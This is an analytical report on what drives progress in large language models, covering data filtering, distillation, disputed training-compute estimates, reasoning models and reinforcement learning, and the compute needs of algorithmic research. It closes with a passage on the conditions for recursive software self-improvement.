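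A model with 7 billion parameters trained mainly on DCLM-Baseline scored 64 percent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times the compute, but the two models differ in more than their data. A cleaner comparison is between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu under the same training recipe. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline did better on all three of the DCLM contest's measures than the same model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 2, even though both datasets were already heavily filtered.

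Li and colleagues judged quality with a simple classifier trained to recognise good documents, and kept the top 10 percent of those that had passed earlier filters. Models trained on the selected text averaged 35.7 on the contest's core tests when the classifier's examples of good documents came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were written instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The best filter thus favoured text that resembles questions and answers, which many of the tests also contain. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the result, since removing overlaps with MMLU did not lower the score.

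Datasets also ranked similarly across scales. The correlation between results at 2 × 10^19 and 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP was 0.84, and for intermediate sizes it was above 0.95. This suggests that a developer can use small runs to choose a filter for large ones.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, concluded the opposite, that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the same archive and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. Then they trained models of different sizes for longer and longer, repeating the text as needed. With 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up with models trained on four of the five filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, the model trained on the unfiltered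 sample eventually beat all five.

Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order to the training data of a 330-million-parameter model. With enough training, the model did better with most of these additions than without them. A model can still learn from a shuffled document about France that "Paris" and "France" occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that false statements would do more harm than shuffled words, but in a small check of documents related to MMLU questions, those supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

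The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they handled the supply of text differently. Filtering helps most when text is plentiful and compute is scarce. Li and colleagues provided about 57 times as many tokens as the model would read at every scale, so even a filter that kept 2 percent left enough text to train the model without repeating any. Mohri and colleagues fixed the supply and kept adding compute, until the models trained on filtered text had read the same few documents many times.

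Frontier developers are somewhere between these two cases. Mohri and colleagues project that, with the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text filtered by RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, or nearly five years of growth at fivefold a year. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest sample they tested had 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the archive. They expect filtering to remain important until compute reaches such levels.

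The gain from better filtering therefore also depends on scale, but it shrinks as scale increases, whereas the transformer's gain over older designs grows. In a frontier run, the same filters would probably give less than the 12-fold gain they gave at 10^19 FLOP, and the recipes would probably give more than their 3.7-fold gain.

### Data made with another model's compute

Filtering often uses one model to improve another's training data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used language models to score the quality of web text. Models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen this way beat models trained on a random sample of the same size. Both used the same amount of compute for training, but scoring the text took additional compute.

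Synthetic data and distillation make this omission far larger. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually stronger. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Ho's figures for Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Counting only the student's training, that is a gain of more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, and training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute to produce a slightly worse model. If the teacher's compute were divided among ten such students, each would account for 13 percent, a gain of about 8-fold.

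Generating the training text with another model also takes compute. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, writes 200 billion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. At 2N operations per token, the writing takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times what the student's training takes. If a model trained on ordinary text would need 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to match the student, the student's training alone uses a tenth as much compute. Including the writing reduces the saving to a factor of about 2.3, and including the teacher's training as well brings the total to about ten times what the model trained on ordinary text would need.

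| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.3 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.25 × 10^24 | 0.1 |

Developers now distil reasoning as well as answers. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) compares ways of choosing which of a teacher model's chains of thought to train a student model on. One method keeps only those that reach the correct answer, another keeps problems that the student gets wrong, and a third uses a separate model to judge how clear and correct the reasoning is. All of them use compute outside the student's training run. If a filter rejects three chains out of four, the teacher has to generate four for every one used in training.

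Whether to count the teacher model's training depends on the question. An estimate of how much compute the world needed to reach a capability for the first time has to include it. The cost for a second developer to copy that capability should include only the student's training and whatever the developer pays for the teacher's outputs. Distillation makes a known capability cheaper to copy, but as Ho points out, it does not let a developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP go beyond that model's capabilities with another 10^25. Ho therefore thinks distillation matters less at the frontier, though he sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

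Distillation may also explain why small models keep getting better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to it most of the threefold yearly fall in the adjusted price of running open models. A commenter objected that distillation is a single invention and should give a single gain. The essay replies that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so small models improve whenever the largest ones do. If that is right, some of the measured software progress in small models is a delayed effect of the compute used to train frontier models, and it would slow if frontier training stopped growing.

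Even with complete records of compute, researchers would disagree about whether to count synthetic data as data or as algorithmic progress. The same commenter would count it as algorithmic, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from games it played against itself. Those games were training data, but a better algorithm produced them. This classification would move a good part of what Millidge calls data progress back to algorithmic progress without any change in the evidence.

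Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they consider its limits a crucial open question, because developers can improve a fixed stock of human text only so much. Forethought expects improving data to get harder once it reaches the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter existing text or pay experts to write down what they know. After that, models have to produce better examples than any they have seen, by thinking for longer or by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought thinks this is possible but slower, and both methods take a lot of compute.

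## What explains the differences between developers

Compute can account for most of the rise in the best score over several years and still poorly predict which of two current models is better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about 470 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, compared with 113 for Llama 2-70B. But when three American companies released leading models within ten days of each other in February 2025, the models trained with more compute scored lower.

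| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |

The margins of error overlap, so the order could be wrong, but a tenfold advantage in compute clearly did not give xAI or OpenAI a large lead. This is partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason at length before it answers, while GPT-4.5 cannot. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller and older model that also cannot reason this way.

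### A regression across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied both what moved the best score upward and what separates models that exist side by side. They collected data on 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β0 + β log10 C + δ + ν + ε.

The left side is the log-odds of y, a model's score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. C is training compute, calculated as 6ND, and β is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it measures progress that all developers share. ν depends only on the developer and covers lasting advantages such as private methods, better data or a good teacher model, which Mertens and colleagues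 call the "secret sauce". β0 is a constant, and ε is the remaining variation specific to each model.

Including ν partly addresses Whitfill's objection that estimates of software progress ignore differences between developers, but ν cannot capture an advantage that a developer gains or loses over time.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. A model that scores 50 percent has log-odds of 0. With ten times the compute, its odds would be e^0.79, or 2.2, and its score would be 2.2/3.2, or 69 percent. A second tenfold increase would bring the score to 83 percent and a third to 91 percent.

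Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a multiple of compute. In the last period δ is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one in the last period.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute's share of a frontier model's performance | 80 to 90% |
| Compute's share of the variation among all 809 models | 32% |
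| Developers' share of that variation | 14% |
| Share specific to individual models | 47% |
| Compute saved by shared progress | 7.5-fold |
| Most efficient developer compared with small developers | about 61-fold |
| Efficient compared with inefficient models of one developer | 41-fold |
| Fall in compute needed for a score of 15%, major developers | 50-fold |

Compute explains a large share of the performance differences among frontier models because leading developers increased it so much. An advantage equivalent to 7.5 or even 61 times the compute matters less when compute itself grows by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Compute explains less of the difference among models in general, because many used similar amounts and still score very differently.

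The makeup of the sample also lowers compute's share. Most entries come from a public leaderboard where anyone could submit an adapted version of an existing model, and 770 of them derive from only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues usually gave an adapted version the token count of its base model. Versions of the same base model therefore have the same recorded compute, and differences between them count as differences between developers or individual models.

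The estimate of 7.5-fold shared progress is less steady than it appears. The estimate for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is already 7.8-fold, so all of the measured progress came before the last period. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2-fold progress, with an error wide enough to include no progress.

### How much developers and their models differ

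The 61-fold figure compares Nvidia with a group of small developers, and Microsoft is almost level with Nvidia. DeepSeek has the lowest estimate of the ten major developers, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the small ones, which makes Nvidia about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are estimated to be 9 to 13 times as efficient as the small developers, but the errors are so large that they may be no more efficient at all. The study is therefore good evidence that some companies make small models unusually efficiently, but not that these three do.

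Microsoft and Nvidia also used other models to build theirs. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger one. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count teacher models as part of the "secret sauce", so their developer term reflects the compute used to train those teachers as well as better methods.

The 41-fold gap between models of one developer is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, after accounting for compute and period. It corresponds roughly to the difference between scores of 65 and 35 percent. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, specialisation and different kinds of fine-tuning may explain it. But ε also includes noise in the test and any error in the estimated compute. If the recorded compute is ten times too high, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is. On MATH Level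 5, a test of difficult mathematics, the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained their models specifically for mathematics.

Preparing a model for a test can also make it seem more efficient in general. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied models whose pretraining included material relevant to a test, though not necessarily its answers. Newer models seemed to use compute better than older ones on MMLU, but both groups followed the same scaling law after adjustment for this preparation. Such preparation may also explain some of the differences between developers on MMLU-Pro.

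### Checking the compute figures

Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 from Llama 2-70B, at 10^23.9 FLOP, to GPT-4.5, at 10^27.6 FLOP. Their figure for Llama 2 agrees with Epoch AI's, but their figure for GPT-4.5 is about ten times Epoch AI's.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or the amount of its training data. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on guesses from *Models Table*, an online list that puts GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. At that size, 10^27.6 FLOP implies about 120 trillion training tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, the list gives total parameters instead of active ones, which makes the compute estimate 6ND (six times parameters times training tokens) too high.

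The hardware provides an independent check on the study's figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At full speed, 100,000 of them would have done only 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 165 days, about a third of the study's figure. 8-bit arithmetic allows twice the speed, but the total would still fall short of the study's figure. Training runs operate well below full speed, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 is much more plausible.

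Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that the figures for closed models are uncertain, and repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on *Models Table*. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3. They put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a 6ND calculation using all 671 billion of its parameters. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives only 37 billion parameters used for each token. With that number and 14.8 trillion training tokens, 6ND comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times less.

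These corrections change the share of the frontier's improvement that compute explains. The score rose from 30.2 percent for Llama 2-70B to 84.6 percent for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2 percent, a gain of 1.8 over Llama 2-70B. The table shows the growth in compute, in powers of ten, multiplied by the gain in log-odds from each tenfold increase.

| Later model | Growth in compute | Gain per tenfold increase | Share of the rise due to compute |
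|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5,000-fold, as in the study | 0.79 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5 | 470-fold, from Epoch AI's figures | 0.79 | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 470-fold, from Epoch AI's figures | 0.47 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79-fold, as in the study | 0.79 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4-fold, counting active parameters | 0.79 | 26% |

In the study's own version, compute explains more than all of the rise to GPT-4.5, and the model's poor efficiency offsets the excess. With Epoch AI's estimate, compute still explains most of the rise, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks so inefficient. The lower gain of 0.47 is the study's estimate for the larger half of major developers' models, which are closer to the frontier. It may be too low, because random errors in compute flatten the fitted line, and compute is hardest to estimate for large closed models. Correcting every model in the sample would also change the 0.79, so the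 shares are rough. But the test without the closed models does not confirm that compute dominates, because other causes explain most of the improvement when DeepSeek-V3's active parameters are counted.

Another weakness of the headline range of 80 to 90 percent is that it measures compute's share of a model's performance, not of its improvement, so it depends on the starting point. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2-70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. Both figures imply a starting point near 10^18 FLOP, a tiny model by modern standards. Starting at 10^22 would reduce Llama 2's share to about 52 percent. Keeping the start at 10^18 but using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5's compute would put GPT-4.5's share at about 79 percent, and the apparent rise in the importance of compute between the two models would almost disappear.

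The 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed score, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which Minitron was made. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia removed the least important parts of a model with 15.6 billion parameters, then retrained the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, six times as much as Flan-UL2.

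A company that already has a large model can save compute by distilling smaller ones from it. Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving at 1.8-fold for a whole family of three models, compared with training each from scratch. Because of this saving, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimates.

Estimates based on the formula 6ND also leave out most post-training compute, because few developers publish how many tokens they use for it. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 0.2 percent of its chip hours, but it matters more for the reasoning models that followed. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models because they had no data on the models' inference compute. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, although compute remained the largest cause.

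Ending the comparison in March 2025 also makes compute look more important. GPT-4.5 was then OpenAI's newest large model. Five months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index with about a sixth of the training compute. A comparison ending with GPT-5 would have shown frontier compute growing only about 80-fold since Llama 2. However, these figures cover only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

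### Keeping up with less compute

Within six months of GPT-5's release, Chinese developers had open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with similar scores. Epoch AI's figures suggest that these models took far less compute to train than GPT-5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
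| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores 154. If software efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, the nearly six months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 account for a factor of 1.7 to 3. That leaves a factor of four to seven for other causes, such as distillation or unusually good methods. However, the estimate of GPT-5's compute could be wrong by a factor of 30, so the remainder might be much larger or might not exist.

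A comparison within one company does not depend on the guess about GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 13 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 from a year earlier, with only about 27 percent more training compute. Part of that gain comes from extra inference compute, because the newer model reasons before it answers.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Ho points out that an efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more. If both companies become three times as efficient, the richer one keeps its tenfold advantage.

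Poorer companies could invent better methods, but Ho doubts that they can do so faster than richer ones. Experiments need compute, some inventions work best at large scale, and richer companies can pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Copying a method is easier than inventing one. Within seven months, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, although they knew only the outline of its design. But the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. A follower that learned a new method instantly would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders continued to improve.

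Ho thinks distillation from a rival's model helps most, though there is little evidence of how much. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The benefit also shrinks in small models. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent, while models trained on its outputs scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Ho guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

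The record of who leads fits this view. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models from any country were four months behind in the first half of 2026, up from three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. One would expect a steady lag if followers copy well but cannot overtake. American companies also have advantages in talent and experience, however, so the lag does not prove that compute is the cause.

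The choice of tests affects the measured gap between developers. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The tests a developer selects may favor its own model. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two.

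Reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is narrowing. In September, Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (2026) described a narrowing gap. US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts thought this was not the only explanation. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

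Even an accurate estimate of the lag would not show how well the developers that are behind could do alone. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could keep building on their own resources, but they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

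## Compute and design beyond the pretraining run

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, probably because OpenAI put more of it into post-training. Models also use compute to answer each question, and developers use it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Even the software around a model often helps by getting the model to do more computation.

### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it must first produce an answer that can be graded. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in the two right attempts more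 likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. Over many problems, the model comes to use methods that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step, more often.

Learning this way takes a lot of compute. Writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and learning from it takes another 6N. Eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each use 80,000 tokens on one problem, and the model learns only which attempts were right. If all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of failing all eight attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable, and the two kinds of training can replace each other only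 up to a point.

Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. New techniques for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training is no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that uses the new techniques. The estimate comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

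This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 cheaply, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model just as large. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time. A larger model takes longer to work through practice problems, every experiment on it costs more, and OpenAI would have needed more post-training data than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI was also short of chips. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, which Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. These are outsiders' inferences, since OpenAI has not explained the decision in this detail.

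GPT-4.5 did about as well as its compute predicted, or slightly better, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. tmychow extrapolated from the scores of eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Many people had taken GPT-4.5 as a sign that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. Pretraining still worked, but developers had found a cheaper way to get the same improvement.

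Developers could not keep scaling up post-training for long without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute would then double the total, compared with adding 2 percent at the start. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

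### Longer answers

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write long chains of thought, so a reasoning model uses more compute every time it answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the combined gain from this training and the extra compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. By that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science.

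Across three tests and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg think this is plausibly more than the transformer contributed, at least on these tests. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than the models they came from. But the curve is based on few models, and Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored other simultaneous improvements, which bend the curve and may hide part of the gain.

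The gain also varies a good deal by task. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10 percent of the tests in Epoch AI's collection, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They showed little improvement at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They improved most at mathematics, probably because a program can check the answers. Most tests consist of questions with checkable answers, so an average over tests probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use.

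Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They credited training with the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking, and longer answers with the further gain from turning it on. The two gains were roughly equal, so a tenfold gain would consist of about 3.2-fold from each, multiplied together. However, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers.

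The philosopher Toby Ord tried to correct for this in October 2025, using the same two models and the same data. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. The older model's score fell somewhat below that line. Ord attributed only this gap to training, because it is the difference between the two models at the same answer length. The table gives the gains in percentage points. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of an American mathematics competition.

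| Test | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH Level 5 came from answers up to 30 times as long, which is just under 6 points for each doubling of length. Each doubling takes more tokens than the last, but going from 16,000 to 32,000 adds no more points than going from 1,000 to 2,000. This rate also explains much of the disagreement with Ho and Berg. Without extended thinking, the newer model wrote at least twice as many tokens as the older one, which would add about 6 points, as much as the entire gain Ord attributes to training.

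Ord's shares understate the contribution of training in one respect. The older model had not learned to make good use of a chain of thought 30 times as long, so most of the gain from longer answers needed the training as well. If longer answers would not have helped the older model at all, the Shapley method would split the 28 points evenly between training and longer answers, giving training 20 of the 34 points on MATH Level 5, or 59 percent instead of 18. Also in that case, removing the training would eliminate all 34 points. Ord's split is still right for working out costs, because it shows how much of the improvement someone has to pay for again with every answer.

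The total compute needed for longer answers depends on how much people use the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Lengthening its answers from 500 to 15,000 tokens adds about 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. The extra compute reaches about a quarter of a percent of the training compute after a million answers, and more than twice the training compute after a billion. *The Price of Progress* concludes that much of the recent progress on advanced tests has only been possible with more expensive models, even though the price of reaching any given score has fallen quickly.

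More recent measurements confirm that reasoning models brought a large change, but they do not separate its two parts. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. To repeat Ord's calculation for newer models, researchers would need to test each reasoning model alongside the model it was built from, and outsiders can rarely get both.

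### Tools, prompts and teams of agents

Before reasoning models, developers often improved a finished model by changing what surrounded it. Davidson and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2023 and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, "scaffolding" (software that breaks a task into steps and calls the model for each one), choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the methods had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5 on the tests where researchers had tried them, and some had more than 20. Methods that needed extra training usually used less than 1 percent of the original training compute for it.

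Those low figures exclude inference. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 20 percent of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts and a program picks out any that work, it succeeds 89 percent of the time. This requires no extra training, but it uses ten times the inference compute. Generating ten essays doesn't help in the same way unless a person or program can reliably recognise the best one.

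Since 2023, developers have moved many of these methods from design into post-training. Thinking step by step was once a prompting method, but reasoning models now learn to do it, and to use tools, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 17.7 percent with tools on a test of expertise in 100 fields, over three points more than without them. A 2025 essay by Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, discusses setups in which several copies of a model work together. Most of these relied on elaborate prompts, but Ho and Denain expect developers to train agents to cooperate instead.

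The clearest change in 2026 is the spread of coding agents, which let a model read files, run commands and test its own changes. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa report that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. The models inside the agents also improved over that year, so the increase doesn't show how much the surrounding software contributed. Running the 2025 model inside the 2026 software would be a much better test.

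Adding agents also has limits. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and combining their work might hold back even millions of automated researchers. If a tenth of a project has to happen one step after another, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent could.

### Compute for experiments

Finding better methods takes compute, as does using them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports Josh You's estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and that experiments took the rest.

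In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how much compute was needed for each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of every experiment in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations a second (about 1,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip).

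| Innovation | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

The experiments for the transformer took about a twenty-thousandth of the compute later used to train Llama 2-70B. ZeRO's inventors hardly had to train anything, but they needed many chips at once to test it. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP.

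Among innovations that took significant compute, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed rose about 2.1-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting cheaper chips.

Barnett then asked which of these innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible if researchers had never been able to use more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The estimate may understate how much progress depends on compute, because published papers leave out failed experiments and the later, larger runs that show whether an idea works at scale. It may also overstate that dependence, because researchers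 with less compute would use it more carefully. The list of innovations leaves out post-training and everything that closed companies keep secret. The count also gives a minor change the same weight as the transformer, so losing half of the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Whether software could improve with compute fixed

A software intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that improves them, even with no more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this loop would speed up without any help from outside. The condition is

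r × e × s > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and s measures how strongly efficiency raises that index. The value of s is about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets r at 1. The loop then sustains itself if e is above about 0.15, meaning that each point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and the engineers were probably exaggerating. At 9 percent, a 1 percent gain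 in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 percent, so progress would slow. The paper predicts that the gain in productivity per point will rise as models get better at research.

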